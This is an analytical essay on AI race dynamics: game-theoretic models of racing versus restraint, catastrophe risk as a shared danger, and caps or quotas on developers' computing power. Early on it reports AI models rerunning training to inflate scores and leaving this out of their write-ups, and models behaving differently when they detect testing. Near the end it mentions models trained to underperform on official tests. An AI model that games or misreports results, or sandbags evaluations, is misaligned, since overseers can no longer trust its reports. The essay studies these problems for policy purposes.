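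### Keeping control of the system

A developer that loses control of its system has not won anything. Aschenbrenner treats this as another reason to want a long lead. A developer that is a year ahead could spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, but developers in a close race could not delay that long without falling behind. He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too".

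That reasoning is sound, but recent leads have been too short to be of much use. A developer with the three-month lead in the growth example could spend all of it on safety and be level with its rival when progress was fastest. It might also have to rely on AI systems to do the safety research, and their reports are not yet trustworthy. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the extra runs out of its write-up, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

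Epoch's researchers caught the problem by checking everything, which may not work on a system more capable than the people checking it. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. None of this proves that a superintelligence would escape control, but control is the premise with the least evidence behind it because no superintelligence exists yet.

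Even if the system obeyed its owners, the whole country might not share in the victory. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to dominate foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it similar power at home. A race would increase this danger, because a government in a hurry would build the system in secret and without consulting the public. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which Aschenbrenner wants that victory to protect.

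### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that states understand what is at stake and want above all to survive. They conclude that if a lead grows, rivals cannot catch up, and the leader gains the power to dominate them, the race would be extremely dangerous even for the state that was ahead.

The first danger to arise is war. If the United States were about to gain permanent dominance over China, China would have a strong reason to stop the American AI project while it still could. It might sabotage data centres by cyberattack or bomb them, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not realise how important the project is, but then they would not be racing. The project might be secret, but a project so large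 would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the leader could not be confident of winning.

The assumptions that would make the AI prize decisive also imply a risk of losing control of the system, so evidence for them weakens the case for rushing to build it. A system able to defeat a nuclear superpower could also defeat the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, and faster growth leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes.

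For these reasons Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma used in models such as RAND's. They prefer a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than race as long as it expects the other to hold back too. The table gives invented values for one of two states, and only one number differs between the two dilemmas.

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
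| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a trust dilemma | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 5, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance alone doesn't change a state's best choice, and only a penalty or a reward can make restraint worthwhile. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might provoke a war or lose control of its system, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Promises and inspections can then change what states do by changing how likely each thinks the other is to hold back.

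So the choice between the two models depends on how likely a government thinks it is to survive if it wins the race. A leader who expects to keep control and doubts that anyone would dare to attack would put the value of racing alone at 5 or more. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop, an attack might not end the other side's programme, and it is hard to imagine starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

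States would have to give up any superintelligence programme, which Katzke and Futerman expect to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This is probably too optimistic, because the acceleration that METR measured took place in a company that sells its models to the public, and the same research serves both civilian AI and superintelligence.

### When belief is enough

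States can race for a decisive advantage even if no such advantage exists. Suppose a government thinks there is only a 24 per cent chance that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. It counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100, and it expects the rival to finish first unless it races. Racing would halve the danger but bring a separate loss of 10. Because racing cuts the expected loss from domination by 12, from 24 to 12, the government races even though it thinks the winner-take-all argument is probably wrong.

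In September 2026 the New York Times reported President Trump's version of the argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party, by contrast, had not stated a clear view on seeking AI that could dominate the world, and was interested mostly in particular uses of AI. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American crash programme could change that, and Mateusz warns that the congressional commission's advice might cause the race it was meant to answer.

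The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that this has already begun, with American export controls on advanced chips encouraging China to build its own supply. The essay considers the greatest danger to be that Washington or Beijing comes to believe the other is ahead. Such a belief would be hard to correct, because companies often don't release their strongest models and have commercial reasons to hide what those models can do. When Britain responded to a false alarm in 1909 by ordering four more battleships, it had time to build them. The essay suggests that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, if it came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough.

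## Shared catastrophe risk: the part of the AI race that resembles a commons

An AI that escaped its developer's control might harm every country, including those that never tried to build one. This danger, which all AI developers share, is the closest thing in their race to a shared resource. A developer that hurries makes it more likely that all its rivals will lose everything, much as each added boat in the hypothetical bay reduces every other boat's catch.

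Nobody can own a piece of this danger, though. A skipper can sell a halibut, but a developer that adds a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe gains only the time it saved by being careless. One developer's risk-taking also leaves the others as free to take risks as before. If three developers each run a separate 10 per cent risk of destroying everyone, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A fourth developer running an equal risk can lower it to about 66 per cent without the others' consent. Economists call such a harm a public bad, meaning that it reaches everyone and that harm to one person does not reduce the harm to others.

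A legal limit on total catastrophe risk would create a shared allowance that developers could use up. Risks are easiest to add together as hazards, the rate at which catastrophe would strike if it had not struck already. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. If a law allowed the whole industry a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and one of three developers used 0.06, the other two would have to share the remaining 0.06, just as a boat that lands half the halibut limit leaves half for the rest of the fleet. The government could instead give each developer a quota of 0.04. Gan describes a related scheme from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it.

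Unlike a halibut quota, which lets its holder catch fish to sell, a risk quota would only let its holder develop AI faster, so its value would depend on what the holder could win by being faster.

### Whether developers already count the danger

People who build a dangerous AI would die in the catastrophe too, so they may already have reason enough to be careful. Matthew Barnett made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, in response to Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). Unlike a factory that dumps its waste on people downstream, an AI company cannot confine extinction to outsiders. Barnett added that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, also spread far beyond the company that finishes first. A company weighing only its own interests would therefore still count a large part of the costs and benefits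 to society.

Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs faster growth against a higher risk of extinction. On this view, companies that hurry do so because they think the risk is lower, or the benefits greater, than their critics do. A rule that binds everyone at once would not settle that disagreement about facts.

Sharpe conceded that his original wording was not quite accurate, but gave an example in which one person has a reason to take a risk that falls equally on two. Pressing a button has a 10 per cent chance of killing both people, and if they survive, whoever pressed it gets $1 million. If each values their own life at $5 million, pressing the button is worth $900,000 minus $500,000, or $400,000, to the person who does it. The other person loses $500,000 on average, so together they are $100,000 worse off.

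Another commenter pointed to gains that a company gets only by being ahead. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while the leader keeps half of its revenue as profit. Some company leaders also fear what a rival would do with a powerful AI. Each company then considers only the risk it would add to what its competitors are already creating. The next company takes that small addition as given and adds its own, so the total risk can become very high even though no company chose it.

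Barnett agreed that competition leads companies to take more risk, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to make research move much faster than the best pace for society.

### The price of one more month

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Three labs each spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research, choose how much to spend on making AI more capable, and use the rest to serve customers. The danger rises with how capable the labs' systems are and how fast they improve, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent.

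Waiting a month therefore gives safety researchers another month to prepare for each later stage, but it also exposes everybody to existing systems for another month. Gan measures the net benefit as the fall in cumulative hazard, counting a fall of 0.01 as 1 per cent. When the labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, a month's delay by all three has a net benefit of just over 8 per cent. The added knowledge adds 10.8 per cent and the added exposure subtracts 2.6 per cent.

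Gan then calculates the smallest benefit for which a lab will accept the delay, and calls it the lab's hurdle. Suppose each lab is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner of the contest gets another $300 billion. Three evenly matched labs then each have a stake worth $200 billion. At the model's interest rate of 3 per cent a year, a month's delay costs each of them 0.25 per cent of that stake, or $0.5 billion.

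If a common rule makes all three labs wait, their chances of winning stay the same. The delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent.

Now suppose that only one lab waits, and that speed does not affect who gets the prize. The lab pays the same $0.5 billion but slows only one of the three projects, so it gets a third of the benefit and its hurdle is 0.75 per cent. The other two labs would gain just as much safety from the delay, but the lab does not count their gain. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the risk that one lab's speed imposes on others.

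In a race, the lab that waits also falls a month behind. Under the contest formula, this lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, an expected loss of $5 billion on the $300 billion prize. This brings the total cost of waiting to $5.5 billion, or 2.75 per cent of the lab's stake. Because the lab gets only a third of the benefit, its hurdle is three times that percentage, or about 8.3 per cent.

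| | Hurdle for one more month | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Separate labs, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Contest, with each lab counting all the harm from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |

The 37 months in the table follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule looks almost like a ban, but even a tiny share of computing power eventually finishes the work, because computing power in the model doubles every six months and so grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. If a rule could delay the labs by at most a year, its best possible result would be a period of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

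### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91 per cent of the reduction. But the hazard externality accounts for more than the remaining 9 per cent. If each lab first had to count all the harm from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39 per cent of the reduction.

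The order in which the two forces are considered matters because their effects multiply. Counting only a third of the harm triples a lab's hurdle, from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent without a contest and from 2.75 to about 8.3 per cent with one. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest.

The answer also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race would be. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of the range. The lower figure, 25 per cent, matches an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

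| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing lab's hurdle for one more month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the less dangerous case, the hazard externality explains more than half of the gap on average. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard externality alone would lead labs to devote more than half of their computing power to capability research. Their haste could then be explained without the contest, although a common rule would also have less danger to remove.

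These results partly support Barnett. With no prize for speed, the labs in the more dangerous case would take 55 months, fairly close to the 69 that would suit them all, because they share the danger. His argument therefore depends heavily on his other claim, that the benefits do not go mainly to whoever finishes first. Private and common interests also agree more easily here because Gan's common rule maximises only the value of the three labs. It leaves out everyone else, including the people who might die and those whom an earlier medical breakthrough might save.

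Adding competitors makes the race faster and riskier. Two racing labs would take about 28 months and run a 53 per cent risk, while four would take less than 15 months and run an 81 per cent risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which dividing the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each firm brings its own computing power, but the main results assume that the industry's total hazard at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of firms. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may research less intensively as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

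These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The contest plays a large part in the 8.3 per cent hurdle mostly because Gan assumes that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research. If the full-speed period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would produce that result. The labs in the scenario also choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react as their rivals advance.

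A more important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow, a month's delay would only prolong the exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks safety researchers can learn little until more capable systems exist should therefore expect much less from a slowdown than Gan does.

### One developer's restraint and everyone's

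In the invented bay, an owner who holds back boats achieves almost nothing, because rivals soon add nearly as many. Restraint works somewhat better against a shared danger. If one lab in Gan's model cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

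Even this modest result depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab will be worth anyway. Rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is relatively large and by speeding up if it is relatively small. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly at the boundary between the two.

A pause by one country might make matters worse. In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down alone, the gap with China would narrow, leaving both countries less room to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might also pause, or might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling in chips. Shulman accepted that both were possible but still expected the gap to close. He favoured an international agreement in which each government restrained its own companies.

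A joint promise without enforcement would also fail in Gan's model. Once all the labs had slowed to the common pace, another month's delay would be worth only 0.25 per cent, below the 8.3 per cent that a racing lab requires, so each would do better by speeding up again.

Requiring more safety work reduces the risk far less if speed is not also limited. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would put the other 75 per cent into capability research, and the risk would fall to 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

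If the labs immediately published every capability finding, they would slow down even without a speed limit. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would advance all three projects together, changing their arrival dates and the total hazard in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research would compare the full danger with the full benefit of finishing sooner, and would choose the same pace that a common rule would set.

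This is far from what AI companies do now. If a lab published its findings six months late, it would keep a six-month head start and much of its reason to race. It could also keep some research private. Foreign rivals could use whatever it published. Gan's model includes only the risk that labs lose control of their systems, so it leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published findings.

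### Why a greater danger may not slow anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not make competitors more careful. In his model, two developers can each deploy a powerful AI, and one must decide whether to go first.

Suppose two developers can each deploy an AI system at a cost of 10. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a safe system earns 40 for the developer that deploys it first. A catastrophe would cost each developer 200. The developer that goes first expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10, a loss of 18. A developer whose rival goes first earns nothing and faces the same danger, so it expects a loss of 40. Going first is better by 22, even though it loses money on average.

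If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead, the first developer would expect to lose 178 and the second 200. The difference would still be 22, because the loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes that are large enough to make a developer want to go first but too small to make deployment worthwhile. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 200, this region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If the loss rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which developers act against their own interests.

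The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. If waiting meant that neither deployed, a developer that waited would get 0 instead of losing 18 or 178, and the size of the catastrophe would then matter a great deal. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will hurry. That may be reasonable when two equal rivals are days from finishing, but a rival that is a year behind cannot deploy tomorrow. Tan acknowledges that reliable monitoring could give a leader that far ahead enough reassurance to wait. Near the end of the race, however, the same monitoring could show a laggard that its rival is about to finish, and the laggard might then rush out an unsafe system.

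A developer's confidence in its own safety work can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. Going first then seems to reduce its expected loss by 20 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, and by 100 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. If each developer thinks it is the more careful one, both have a reason to hurry, and that reason is stronger the more they fear a catastrophe.

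Tan proposes two remedies, a financial penalty and a division of the prize. To make developers wait as long as would be best for both of them, the penalty for an unsafe system would have to be twice one side's loss from a catastrophe, and the developer would have to deposit the money in advance. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that for the end of the world, though a smaller penalty would still help. The second remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. An even split would remove any gain from being first, but in the example 44 per cent would be enough, or 49 per cent if a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000.

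The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows how the danger can cancel out and when it does not. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates beats one that does not 70 per cent of the time. The table gives one country's expected results.

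| This country's choice | Other country holds back | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, shared cost 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate, shared cost 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Hold back, shared cost 30 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate, shared cost 30 | 46 | 30 |

If the other country accelerates, accelerating is better by 16 whatever the shared cost, for the same reason as in Tan's model. If the other country holds back, the better choice depends on the shared cost. At a cost of 10, accelerating still gains 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, accelerating loses 14, so each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Mutual restraint is stable when the shared cost exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of being first and second and *x* is the chance that a country holding back will beat one that accelerates.

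Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates all the danger, but they recognise that a second might add more. If the second country's acceleration raised the shared cost by more than another 16, it would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing. The outcome therefore depends on how much danger the second country adds, and Gan and Tan make different assumptions about such additions. In Gan's model, each of three labs contributes a third of the total hazard, while in Tan's main model, a developer that stays out of the race does not reduce the danger at all.

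Repeated interaction makes restraint easier to sustain, but less so than in a fishery. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries earn something from ordinary AI in every round until one of them reaches human-level AI. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of reaching human-level AI in any round, restraint is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.7 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint must earn 6 more per round. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as human-level AI gets closer, and once a country reaches it, there is no later round in which to punish a cheater.

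### How likely a catastrophe must be

A philosophy teacher derives a condition for stable restraint in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Let *W* be the gain from winning the race with a system that stays under control, *D* the loss from doom, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds the system, both get 0.

When the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Holding back is better if that figure is negative, which happens when

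*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Restraint can be stable when the chance of doom is above 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or above 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the race is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In the story behind the name "stag hunt", two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if the other seems likely to leave.

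Restraint is possible above the threshold but still risky. If the rival builds, the chance of doom is the same whether or not the other side does, so holding back only gives up the chance of winning. The post assumes that losing to a rival's well-controlled AI is as bad as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both race. Under those assumptions, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. The next table applies this condition when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

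| Chance of doom | How sure a side must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

The post notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that an agreement should be possible by their own estimates. But at exactly 10 per cent, a leader who accepts the nine-to-one ratio would need to be certain that the rival would comply. At 20 per cent, a slightly less than even chance of compliance would be enough. Inspections matter most to people who think the risk is only just above their threshold.

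Not everyone would put the ratio at nine to one. One commenter suggested that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, because a winner might control vast resources far into the future. A person in power might also hope that AI would prevent their own death from ageing. If *W* equals *D*, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The post criticises Hunter Ash for a similar view, that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

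Competitors can also disagree about *q*. As act65 points out, developers have no shrinking stock to change their minds. They will see the race as a stag hunt only if evidence and argument persuade them that they would probably lose control of what they built. Each must also know that the others have been persuaded.

### Rivals who can see each other

Firms that can watch each other may restrain themselves without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own systems improve and less as its rival's improve, and there is no final prize.

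Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when they race, and safety research moves at 40 per cent of their top speed. If they slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 4 per cent a year, so racing adds 6 percentage points. When the firms start level and the hazard from racing is constant, both do better by slowing down only if that hazard exceeds 6 per cent a year. If safety research moved at 70 per cent of their top speed, racing would add only 3 points, and both would do better by slowing down if the hazard exceeded 3 per cent a year.

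Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, either can persist, because two firms will race if each expects the other to race and hold back if each expects the other to hold back.

A greater danger can therefore slow these firms, contrary to Tan's result. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, and a follower needs time to catch up. A leader can reduce the danger it faces by pausing, which the developer in Tan's model cannot do. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about other victims.

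Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it is tempted to speed up. AI companies already have some time to do this, because they use new models internally before releasing them.

### Whether developers ask for a slowdown

Barnett proposed testing his view by looking at what companies lobby for. If they wanted everyone to slow down but felt they could not do it alone, they would lobby for measures to slow the whole industry, while going as fast as they could in the meantime. In 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, which he took as a sign that the companies might not want a much slower pace even if everyone adopted it.

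The companies' public position has since changed. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. Employees had made a similar request in July. These statements are some evidence against Barnett's conclusion, but they commit the companies to very little, and OpenAI's opposition to mandatory state audits supports the conclusion. A leading company's campaign for a binding limit on its own speed would be stronger evidence against it.

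Barnett could also reply that the executives have changed their minds about the facts. If they now think AI is more dangerous than they did in 2025, they might want to slow down even without a conflict between private and common interests.

Even if AI companies lobbied sincerely, that would not prove they did so out of fear of catastrophe. Competitors for a single prize keep more of its value if all of them spend less, so they would want a limit on spending even if the prize were harmless. Critics of the companies' proposals warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

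## Whether caps and quotas would work on AI developers

The halibut regulators could cap the catch itself, which was what skippers sold. Nobody can measure AI progress that directly, so a government that wanted to slow it would have to limit something related, such as the computing power that developers use for research. The choice of what to limit would affect how many of the six conditions that let shares work for fish and oil also held for AI.

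### What a government could cap

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes four kinds of limit for American developers. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which developers would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers with existing models, leaving none to train new ones.

Another option would require developers to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it and share the findings with its rivals. In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 5 per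 cent of computing power at all three racing labs would lengthen the period he studies from 18 months to about 33 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent.

A government could instead restrict which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. If models' research ability doubles every nine months, the newest permitted model is half as able as the best one. If it doubles every three months, the permitted model is an eighth as able. The rule therefore slows research most when progress is fastest. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, because if they are right the rule will slow research only a little.

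The remaining option is to cap the risk of catastrophe that each company may run, at perhaps 1 per cent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if a government could do it well, because it would reward a developer for choosing a safer but less efficient design. The project also calls the 1 per cent figure "enormously high", since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also would not cap the total risk. Three developers that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month would together have a 42 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months, and a 60 per cent chance within 30.

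*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes that a regulator cap the computing power used for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for shares of it. Riskier developers would need more permits for the same amount of computing power. Suppose two developers each hold 120 permits. One with strong safeguards might need 0.8 permits per unit of computing power and could use 150 units, while a careless one might need 1.5 and could use only 80. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the limit.

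The regulator would also have to decide who gets the permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two ways to give them away, although its own scheme aims to save energy and help smaller companies, not to prevent catastrophe. The first bases each company's permits on its past use, reduced by the same proportion for every company. This would repeat the halibut council's mistake, because developers who expected it would use as much computing power as they could before the cut-off date. The second multiplies a company's current output by an efficiency standard, so a growing company gets more permits and the total has no fixed ceiling.

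### What a share would be worth

A regulator can divide computing power into quotas, as it can a halibut catch, but developers want computing power partly for the competitive position it brings, which may not be proportional to their share. Suppose three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the permits and, as in the standard contest formula, each one's chance of winning is proportional to its share raised to some power. If the power is 1, their chances are also 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If it is 4, their chances are 87, 11 and 2 per cent, so the smallest developer has almost no stake in the agreement despite holding a fifth of the permits.

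Trading can make this worse. Suppose the smallest developer sells all its permits to the largest. At a power of 1, the other developer's chance of winning stays at 30 per cent. At a power of 4, the buyer gains 10 percentage points and the seller loses only 2, so they can easily agree on a price. But the other developer's chance falls from 11 to 3 per cent. The Washington treaty banned sales of warships for much the same reason. Christoph expects trading to move permits to their most valuable uses. That works for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but in a contest the highest bidder may be the developer closest to winning.

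However, much of what AI companies earn is easy to divide. Under a 70 per cent minimum for customers, every developer could keep selling its existing models and would not have to replace them so soon. That might satisfy a company that mainly wants revenue, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a decisive strategic advantage.

### What restraint leaves behind

act65's 2025 essay lists three features of fisheries that AI lacks: a stock that depletes, repeated rounds and visible damage. The essay ranks joint restraint among AI developers as the best outcome for humanity but only the second best for each developer, who would rather race while the others hold back. A shrinking stock can change that ranking for fishers, since fish breed when boats stay in port, but waiting does not change it for AI developers.

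Restraint by AI developers leaves more safety knowledge for later systems, making them less dangerous, much as restraint in fishing leaves more fish in the sea. But no quota can reserve this benefit for the developers who held back. The danger from rivals' systems would fall just as much for a developer that cheated as for one that complied.

A long pause would also let unused computing power build up if developers kept buying chips. If their computing power doubled every six months, they would have sixteen times as much after two years. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" because it could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. A fishery that reopens after two years has more fish, whereas AI developers would have more safety knowledge but also a much greater ability to race.

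### Whether there would be another round

A halibut regulator who sets the limit too high can lower it next year. Act65 observes that the AI race, in the most pessimistic accounts, has only one round, because whoever finishes first locks in the result. Nobody could then correct a bad limit or punish a developer that cheated.

Developers would choose how fast to go many times before one gained a decisive advantage, and the threat of renewed racing could restrain them until then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each promise to keep to a safe pace as long as the other does, and to race forever after any breach. The promise holds if both firms would earn more from permanent restraint than from permanent racing and each can see what the other is doing.

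Their formulas also show how much secrecy is possible before such a promise breaks down. Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent. Safety research moves at 40 per cent of the firms' top speed, and they discount future profits by 15 per cent a year. If racing brings a constant hazard of 6.5 per cent a year, restraint lasts only if neither firm can hide its progress for more than about nine months. At 8 per cent, the limit rises to more than three years. So firms need less inspection when racing is more dangerous. However, these firms have no final prize to win, so the result is more reassuring about a lasting market than about a race that ends with a winner.

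### What a hidden lead would gain

An extra boat in the well-run bay did almost no harm, but the effect of a secret advance in AI depends on decisiveness (κ in Gan's contest formula). A limit that every developer obeys doesn't change the gaps between them, so a developer that secretly moves ahead still improves its odds of winning, as Gan points out.

Suppose three evenly matched developers accept a limit, and one of them secretly gains three months. Its chance of winning rises from 33 to 38.5 per cent at Gan's value of κ, 0.075 per month, so the hidden lead is worth about 5 per cent of the prize. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching the developer and can only fine it afterwards, the fine must be at least twice that gain, or about 10 per cent of the prize, to deter cheating. At a κ of 1, the developer's chance of winning rises to 91 per cent, and the fine must exceed the whole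 prize.

| κ per month | Chance of winning with a hidden three-month lead | Fine needed if the cheat keeps its lead | Fine needed if getting caught also cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 38.5% | 10% of the prize | 5% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 21% | 11% |
| 1 | 91% | 115% | 58% |
| 5 | over 99% | 133% | 67% |

If the prize is $300 billion, a fine of 115 per cent of the prize is about $346 billion. A company worth $100 billion that cheated and still lost could not pay it, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay.

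The more decisive the contest, the shorter the secret lead a cheat needs. At a κ of 1, a secret lead of one week helps a cheat about as much as a lead of three months does at a κ of 0.075. Inspectors who could rule out any hidden lead longer than a month would therefore protect the agreement well at a κ of 0.075 but hardly at all at a κ of 1.

### Counting computing power and risk

Computing power is the easiest to count of the things a government might cap. The most powerful systems need chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, and Christoph notes that cloud companies already bill customers by the hour for each processor. But as methods improve, a fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable systems. If training costs fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about 65 per cent a year just to hold ability steady. Developers with fewer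 chips would also look for better algorithms, much as skippers with fewer days at sea buy faster boats.

Developers could also split a large training run into pieces that each stay below the legal threshold. If the government capped models' abilities instead, developers could train a model to do badly on the official tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's records for signs of cheating.

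Risk is the hardest quantity to measure. Buyers can weigh halibut after it is caught, but risk assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use a vague estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do under a rule that every developer must use 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers. Regulators therefore face a trade-off, because the quantities that are easiest to verify are only loosely related to the danger.

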